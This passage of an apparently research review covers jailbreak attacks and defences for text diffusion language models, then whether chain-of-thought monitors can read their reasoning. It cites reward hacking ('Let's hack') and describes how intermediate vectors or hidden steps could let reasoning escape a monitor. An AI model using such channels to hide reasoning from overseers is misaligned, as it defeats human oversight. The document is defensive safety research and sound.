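One version of SADDER corrects every blank at first and becomes selective later. On harmful requests to the chat model Dream, it lowered the success rate of PAD, an attack that plants compliant phrases in the response, from 51.7 to 42.7 percent. It also cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 55.5 to 17.9 percent. However, harmful answers to the unsafe prompts in that test rose from 0 to 6.9 percent, so refusals fell partly because the model had become less cautious.

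### Reopening the first block

DiffuGuard's second stage removes text that the model has already committed. It averages the network's internal states twice, once for the bare harmful request ($h_0$) and once for the full attack prompt at the first step ($h_1$), and measures

$$\mathrm{SD} = 1 - \frac{h_0 \cdot h_1}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_1\|}$$

A large value suggests that the text around the request has changed how the model responds to it. If the value exceeds a threshold once the first block is complete, the system blanks a random share of that block, bans the removed tokens and has the model fill the gaps again. For the check to work, the defender must be able to separate the request from the attacker's additions. This is realistic when an attacker inserts text into the canvas, but much less so when the whole prompt disguises the request.

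The results fit this limitation. On LLaDA, the repair stage made no difference to disguised requests, but it lowered PAD's success rate from 90.0 to 59.6 percent. Averaged over four models and six attacks, the two stages together lowered the attack success rate from 47.9 to 27.8 percent. A reminder in the prompt to behave safely did nearly as well alone, at about 33 percent, and combining it with the two stages lowered the rate to 14.7 percent. Li and colleagues report a negligible slowdown and no significant rise in false alarms on harmless queries.

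Lee and colleagues combine steering with removal. At every step, their system averages the internal states of the committed tokens and measures how far the average points in the harmful direction. If this exceeds a threshold, the system pushes the states at the blanks towards those of a refusal, and it pushes harder as the risk grows. After the first block (32 of 128 tokens), a small classifier estimates whether the response is unsafe. If so, the system blanks the whole block and 80 percent of the prompt, and the model fills both in again while the steering continues.

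Across three attacks on JailbreakBench requests, the method lowered LLaDA's average attack success rate from 41.4 to 22.7 percent, but Dream's only from 18.5 to 17.3 percent. It used 19.5 percent more computation and lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score. Wrong refusals on XSTest rose slightly for LLaDA and fell from 33 to 24 percent for Dream. Refusal rates probably understate the harm of false alarms, because a user whose harmless prompt triggers the classifier gets an answer generated with four-fifths of the question missing. The threshold for LLaDA is also low, at an estimated 12 percent chance of harm.

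When Lee and colleagues moved the check from a quarter of the way through the response to the end, the attack success rate rose from 59.3 to 76 percent. Checking after every block instead of only after the first lowered the rate from 59.3 to 52.6 percent but doubled the extra computation.

### Acting before or after a token is committed

SAD, SADDER and DiffuGuard's noise try to stop the model from generating harmful tokens, while DiffuGuard's repair and Lee and colleagues' remasking remove them afterwards. The difference is clearest against DIJA, an attack that surrounds the blanks with harmful text. The table gives DIJA's success rate in percent on the instruction-tuned LLaDA and separates the components of each defence where the published results allow it.

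| Defence | When it acts | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard, noise only | Before commitment | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| SAD | Before commitment | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, steering only | Before commitment | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| DiffuGuard, repair only | After commitment | 98.7 | 51.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, remasking only | After commitment | 85.5 | 73.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, both | Before and after | 85.5 | 63.4 |

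Prevention alone has almost no effect because the attacker's text is present before the first step. Removal works better if it includes that text. When Lee and colleagues blanked the first block but left the prompt intact, the attack still succeeded 82.0 percent of the time. A retained rationale can restore an old answer in a similar way. A2D, which retrains the model, was far more effective against canvas attacks than any of these defences.

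Prevention can do more when most of the harmful text is still unwritten. SAD lowered PAD's success rate on LLaDA from 45.6 to 29.6 percent, although PAD also places some text in the response. Removing committed tokens may add little for ordinary toxic continuations. Letting SADDER reopen one committed token per step changed LLaDA's unsafe rate from 29.4 to 28.3 percent on one prompt set and from 29.9 to 30.6 percent on the other, and required 7 to 15 extra passes.

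In uniform diffusion, steering doesn't have to be applied before a token is committed. On UDLM, a small model of this kind, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5 to 45.9 percent, slightly better than SAD's best result of 47.4 percent. On Duo, another such model, SAD was safer than SADDER at every steering strength.

The order bias affects each method differently. SAD's window covers the first quarter of the steps, when a model that tends to fill in tokens from left to right is mostly writing the opening. A response that turns harmful later therefore gets little protection. If the model fills in EOS or the brackets of a JSON object first, much of the guidance would fall on harmless tokens. SADDER picks blanks by their content, so it depends less on where the harm appears, but in a masked model it still has to reach a blank before the decoder fills it.

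DiffuGuard's noise weakens the order bias. It moves some early commitments further from the known text, where predictions are less reliable, which probably explains the loss on GSM8K. The two methods that reopen the first block rely on the order between blocks, not within them, and they work early only if the blocks are short. In the SAD experiments, which included DiffuGuard, one block covered all 128 tokens, so a check after the first block came only when the response was complete.

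### Why the results can't be ranked

The undefended success rates for DIJA in the table above range from 59.5 to 98.7 percent for the same attack on the same model. The experiments used different harmful requests, decoding settings and judges, so a larger drop in one paper doesn't show that its method is better. Four groups of experiments tested DiffuGuard against DIJA on Dream, with these attack success rates in percent:

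| Test | Without defence | With DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 99.2 | 6.9 |
| Yusuf and colleagues (SAD) | 61.7 | 6.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 35.8 | 56.7 |
| Yusuf and colleagues (SADDER), HarmBench judge | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| The same outputs, Llama Guard judge | 80.7 | 84.0 |

In Lee and colleagues' test, the defence made Dream less safe and raised the success rate of a simple prompt attack on it from 0 to 35.4 percent. This may be because the noise displaced refusals that Dream would otherwise have committed first, but the thresholds may also have been better suited to other settings.

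The last two rows come from the same responses. HarmBench's judge checks whether a response carries out the particular harmful request, while Llama Guard checks whether the text is unsafe in general. DiffuGuard's repair raised the perplexity of these responses from 11.4 to 537, so many were probably too garbled to help an attacker but still contained enough harmful wording for Llama Guard to flag them. When the repair could change only the model's own tokens and not the attacker's, perplexity was 46.6, and 69.3 percent of the attacks succeeded according to HarmBench's judge.

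## What a monitor can read from the denoising steps

Safety checks during denoising look for harmful wording, but misbehaviour doesn't always leave any. A model that cheats on a programming task can submit code that looks normal, and the only sign of cheating may be in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the answer. Developers therefore use monitors, usually other language models, to read this reasoning and flag suspicious cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often state this openly in their reasoning, for example by writing "Let's hack".

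### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Within one pass of an autoregressive transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a high layer back to a low one. If the model computes an intermediate result in its top layers and needs many more layers to process it, it has to write a token and read that token in the next pass. Any chain of computation longer than one pass must therefore go through the text.

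Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and they distinguish it from a propensity to do so. Models often write down reasoning they could have done internally, but training could remove this habit. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring, though it guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, so the model could still leave out the incriminating part. People can usually read the text because the model learned from human writing.

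A second advantage of autoregressive text for a monitor is that each token can depend only on the tokens before it. A diffusion model doesn't necessarily have either advantage. Its design determines what form information can take when it passes from one denoising step to the next, and a later token in a canvas can influence an earlier one.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the first advantage into a number. They treat the whole process of generation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, for example, because the additions can run in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. The depth of a function $f$ is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes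 it:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P)$$

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read, such as the written tokens. If $f^u$ is the function that computes readable point $u$ from the readable points before it, the opaque serial depth is the largest $\mathrm{Depth}(f^u)$ over all $u$. It measures the longest computation the model can do without passing through a readable intermediate state.

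The longest serial computation that an autoregressive model can do without producing readable tokens is a single forward pass, however long the response. If nobody could read the chain of thought, a chain of 1,000 tokens would make this unreadable computation about 1,000 times as long. A text diffusion model is also limited to a single pass, provided that its denoising steps exchange only readable tokens.

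Each step in DiffusionGemma receives the canvas and, for every position, a vector that summarizes the previous step's predictions there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind calculated the depth for a context of 256,000 tokens, with and without the assumption that these vectors are readable.

| Model | States between steps | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
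|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | none | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. At the usual 12 to 16, the depth would be about a third as large. The ratio of 28.6 is also rough, since by formula 48 unreadable steps should be about 48 times as deep as one pass. The difference probably arises because the software that computed the bounds counts a sorting operation that Engels and colleagues don't regard as real serial computation. Sorting inflates the figure for Gemma 4 more than the figure for each denoising step, because Gemma 4's figure includes sorting a long context, while each step's includes sorting only a 256-token canvas.

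Either way, whether DiffusionGemma can do far more hidden reasoning than Gemma 4 depends on whether people can read the vectors.

### Reducing the vectors to a few tokens

The vector at position $i$ is an average of the vocabulary's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network), weighted by the model's predictions:

$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e(v)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $e(v)$ is its embedding. If the model gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.35 at some position, the next step receives a blend of the two, plus small contributions from all the other tokens. Those small contributions could in principle carry a hidden message.

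Engels and colleagues tested this by removing them. In one version, they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.03 and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In the example, "cat" and "dog" would keep their values, and the other 0.05 would no longer distinguish between tokens. In another version, they kept only the eight most likely tokens. They applied each change at every position and step, and ran DiffusionGemma on benchmarks of coding, competition math and graduate-level science. Both versions scored as well as the unmodified model.

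So the model doesn't need the unlikely tokens for these tasks. But the filtered vectors still contain the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which can also carry information. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up study, leaves less room for such information by keeping only the single most likely token. This often made the model repeat one token endlessly with the standard sampler. But the model largely kept its performance when given twice as many steps and a stricter rule for accepting tokens, which suggests that the truncation had disrupted the sampler rather than removed essential reasoning.

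#### What the tokens were

A few tokens per position are useful to a monitor only if they make sense. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma respond to 800 real user prompts and compared the tokens that passed each filter with the finished text. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched the final token at its own position or within ten positions of it, or if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to such a token.

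With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85 percent of the tokens met this standard even in the first steps. They were mostly guesses at the final text, sometimes in slightly the wrong place. The standard is too strict for chance matches to explain this result, since it admits at most about 1,070 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, or 0.4 percent. Common words and punctuation will match by chance more often than that.

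The top-eight filter was less reassuring. Late in a run, the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the other seven are arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry information.

#### Tasks that use the alternatives

The follow-up study found a few tasks in which the less likely tokens do matter. One prompt asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally wrote "G, J". Partway through denoising, the experimenters raised the probability of H at the first position, but kept it below that of G. One step later, the most likely answer had changed from J to K, which is three places after H. When they raised several letters' probabilities at once, those of the matching answers tended to rise together, so the model can apply a simple shift to several candidates in parallel.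 The same test with multiplication showed no significant effect.

In the other task, the model did something similar without interference. When asked for a palindrome made of words, it first favoured "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" and then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had gained probability over several steps while the first was still on the canvas. Removing its tokens from the vectors prevented the switch. In both tasks, the alternatives were ordinary tokens that a person could have read.

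### A readable state and an understood process

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency means people can understand snapshots of the computation, and algorithmic transparency means they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. For example, someone who knows the chess pieces can understand each position in a film of a game but may still have no idea why a player sacrificed the queen.

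Opaque serial depth covers only the first kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a readable point shows part of the computation at one moment and doesn't explain the algorithm. A written chain of thought often explains it, because models imitate people who lay out their reasoning in order. Text diffusion may lose this benefit even if its opaque serial depth is just as low. Engels and colleagues studied individual runs of DiffusionGemma to find out what such a loss might look like.

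#### Non-chronological reasoning

They asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, before most of the words were settled, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 1 at every position beyond 55. The final response had 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

Adding up each position's probability of not being padding gives the expected length of the output. For example, four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 give an expected length of 1.9 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate was close to the true length after one denoising step and almost exact by the third.

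Code also tends to appear out of order. In one run, the model wrote the function's name first, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments that appear above the loop.

As in Google DeepMind's arithmetic example, a wrong answer at the top can change as the model fills in the reasoning below it. When Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, the leading answer changed within three steps from 9, which counts 400 itself, to the correct 8. In other runs, an early wrong answer stayed in place.

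#### Token and sequence smearing

Sometimes the model predicts a word before it has settled where the word will go. While writing a function that checks for balanced brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at several neighbouring positions in the function's description. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. It didn't occur when the task was to continue a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before and the model can't predict far ahead.

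In sequence smearing, two versions of a longer passage overlap in the predictions. At step 3 of the run about square numbers, the answer could still have had one digit or two. A second digit moves all the following text one place to the right, so the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of the two alignments. In the two-digit version, the most likely answer was 12, but that version had almost disappeared from the predictions one step later.

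A monitor that takes the top token at each position from such a mixture of versions could read a sentence that the model never favoured as a whole. In this case the versions differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues looked for runs that held two passages with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing example.

#### Intermediate-context reasoning

The clearest problem for a monitor came from a prompt that asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like Fibonacci's, in which each number is the sum of earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The ordinary Fibonacci sequence would start 1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8. The model has to use the 3 to calculate later numbers without showing it.

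When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, calculated the following numbers, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those numbers had settled. The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but it doesn't appear in the finished text, so a monitor would need the intermediate canvases to see it. The method sometimes failed because "Gold" never replaced the 3.

These are selected runs, and nobody has measured how often such behaviour occurs. The summary *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (Engels et al., 2026) concludes that the model is still less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

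### Conclusions that come before their reasons

A diffusion model may generate a conclusion before the reasons for it, and the conclusion may shape those reasons, even though the finished text usually presents the reasons first.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA 500 factual claims with evidence for each and prompted it to write a short justification and a verdict of true or false. LLaDA settled on the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt told it to put the justification first. The finished output then reads as an argument leading to a verdict, which is not the order in which LLaDA settled on them.

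Devasier then stopped the model from committing the verdict until it had written a given share of the justification.

| Share written before the verdict | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 86.2% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% |

Delaying the verdict through the first quarter of generation made no difference, probably because that quarter was mostly JSON formatting. Delaying it further reduced accuracy, because LLaDA often predicted the right verdict early, then switched to a wrong one as errors accumulated in the justification. Forcing a model to generate its reasoning in the order it appears on the page would make its text easier to monitor, but here it would also have made the answers worse.

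In another test, Devasier put a wrong verdict in the output and held it fixed while LLaDA filled in the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In 37 percent it supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13 percent with invented facts. The rest failed in other ways. In one case, LLaDA made up a September date to justify a wrong verdict against a claim about a judge's confirmation in October 2020. A monitor that read only the finished text could mistake such a justification for the model's actual reason.

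Checking a claim against supplied evidence is easy, and the necessity argument predicts that reasoning matters more when the problem is hard. The follow-up study of DiffusionGemma supports this prediction. It replaced part of the written reasoning with random tokens and recorded whether the answer changed. Answers to hard problems changed more often. They also settled after the reasoning was in place, whereas answers to easy problems settled before it. The set of problems was small and the result is a correlation, but it suggests that written reasoning is most informative on the tasks where monitoring matters most.

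Autoregressive models also rationalize. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' answers often become stable well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no effect on performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when an answer forms inside the model with when it appears in the text, and found frequent mismatches across nine open-weight models.

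In autoregressive text, a token can influence only the tokens after it, so a sentence written after the answer became stable can't have contributed to it. In a diffusion model's finished canvas, a sentence's position doesn't show whether it contributed to the answer, because any token may have influenced any other.

### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's output what the model did and why. Engels and colleagues measured it with a public set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Most of the tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor has to detect its influence in the text. Other tests use problems that require a known theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used it.

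The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable on the only six of the twelve datasets that allowed a comparison. Four of these involved changed prompts and two involved known theorems. On five others, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, so there was nothing to detect. The twelfth tests whether a model lies about having completed a task when the image is missing, and DiffusionGemma never lied.

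This result is encouraging, but the cases that would worry an overseer most were dropped from the comparison. These were the test for lying and a test in which a model has a reason to give wrong answers on purpose. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a model that tries to conceal something.

The comparison may understate DiffusionGemma's monitorability, because it wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every dataset, and shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor. But DiffusionGemma's responses ran over many canvases, and its reasoning is autoregressive from one canvas to the next. Engels and colleagues point out that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower. Tasks that need fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning would test this.

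Autoregressive models also differ in how monitorable they are, so matching one isn't a fixed standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the intermediate canvases add

The monitors in these tests read only finished text. With the intermediate canvases, a monitor could also see whether the answer settled before the reasoning, which tokens the model used and then overwrote, and which alternatives it dropped. The canvases would show the missing 3 for the number sequence and, for Devasier's claims, that the verdict came first.

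If a masked diffusion model never changes committed tokens, the record can be very small, because the finished text and the step at which each token was committed are enough to reconstruct the canvas at every step. DiffusionGemma needs a fuller record because its tokens can change and vectors also carry its predictions from one step to the next. At 12 steps per canvas, the leading predictions alone come to 3,072 tokens for every 256 tokens of text. Engels and colleagues expect that this would make monitoring considerably more expensive. Logging only the positions where the leading prediction changed would produce a shorter record and might keep most of the useful information.

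Nobody has yet tested whether monitors do better with this material. Engels and colleagues list the question as an open problem and suggest that the material could make diffusion models more monitorable than autoregressive ones. Even a complete record would show only when each token appeared, not which other tokens caused it to appear. To establish causes, researchers would have to change a token partway through and rerun the remaining steps, as Liao and Li did with rationales.

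### How far the result carries

Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend heavily on how Google DeepMind designed and trained this model. The vectors are averages of token embeddings, which pushes them towards readable content. Converting Gemma 4 used less than a tenth of Gemma 4's training tokens, according to Google DeepMind, so an unreadable code had little chance to develop. A model with larger canvases, less constrained vectors or much more reinforcement learning on final answers might be far less transparent.

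In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning comes from training on human-understandable material and the model still treats them as that kind of data. LLaDA and Dream meet this standard because their steps exchange only tokens and blanks. DiffusionGemma's vectors can hold mixtures that correspond to no token, so it does not meet the standard, and they class it as having high opaque serial depth.

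Both groups agree on what the vectors are, but they need the measure for different purposes. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, want a rule that developers can apply before training a model. They also doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and expect such tools to work less well on larger models. For DiffusionGemma as released, the experiments are better evidence than a general rule, and they support the lower figure. The rule is safer for a planned model, because developers can run the experiments only after paying to train it.

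Sheffield and colleagues don't think a low depth is sufficient, either. They suspect that even token-only diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because they reason all over the canvas and the intermediate text may look garbled. They expect heavy reinforcement learning to widen the gap. As a remedy, they consider counting a state as readable only if the model writes few tokens per pass, so that a sentence at a time might qualify but 10,000 tokens at a time would not.
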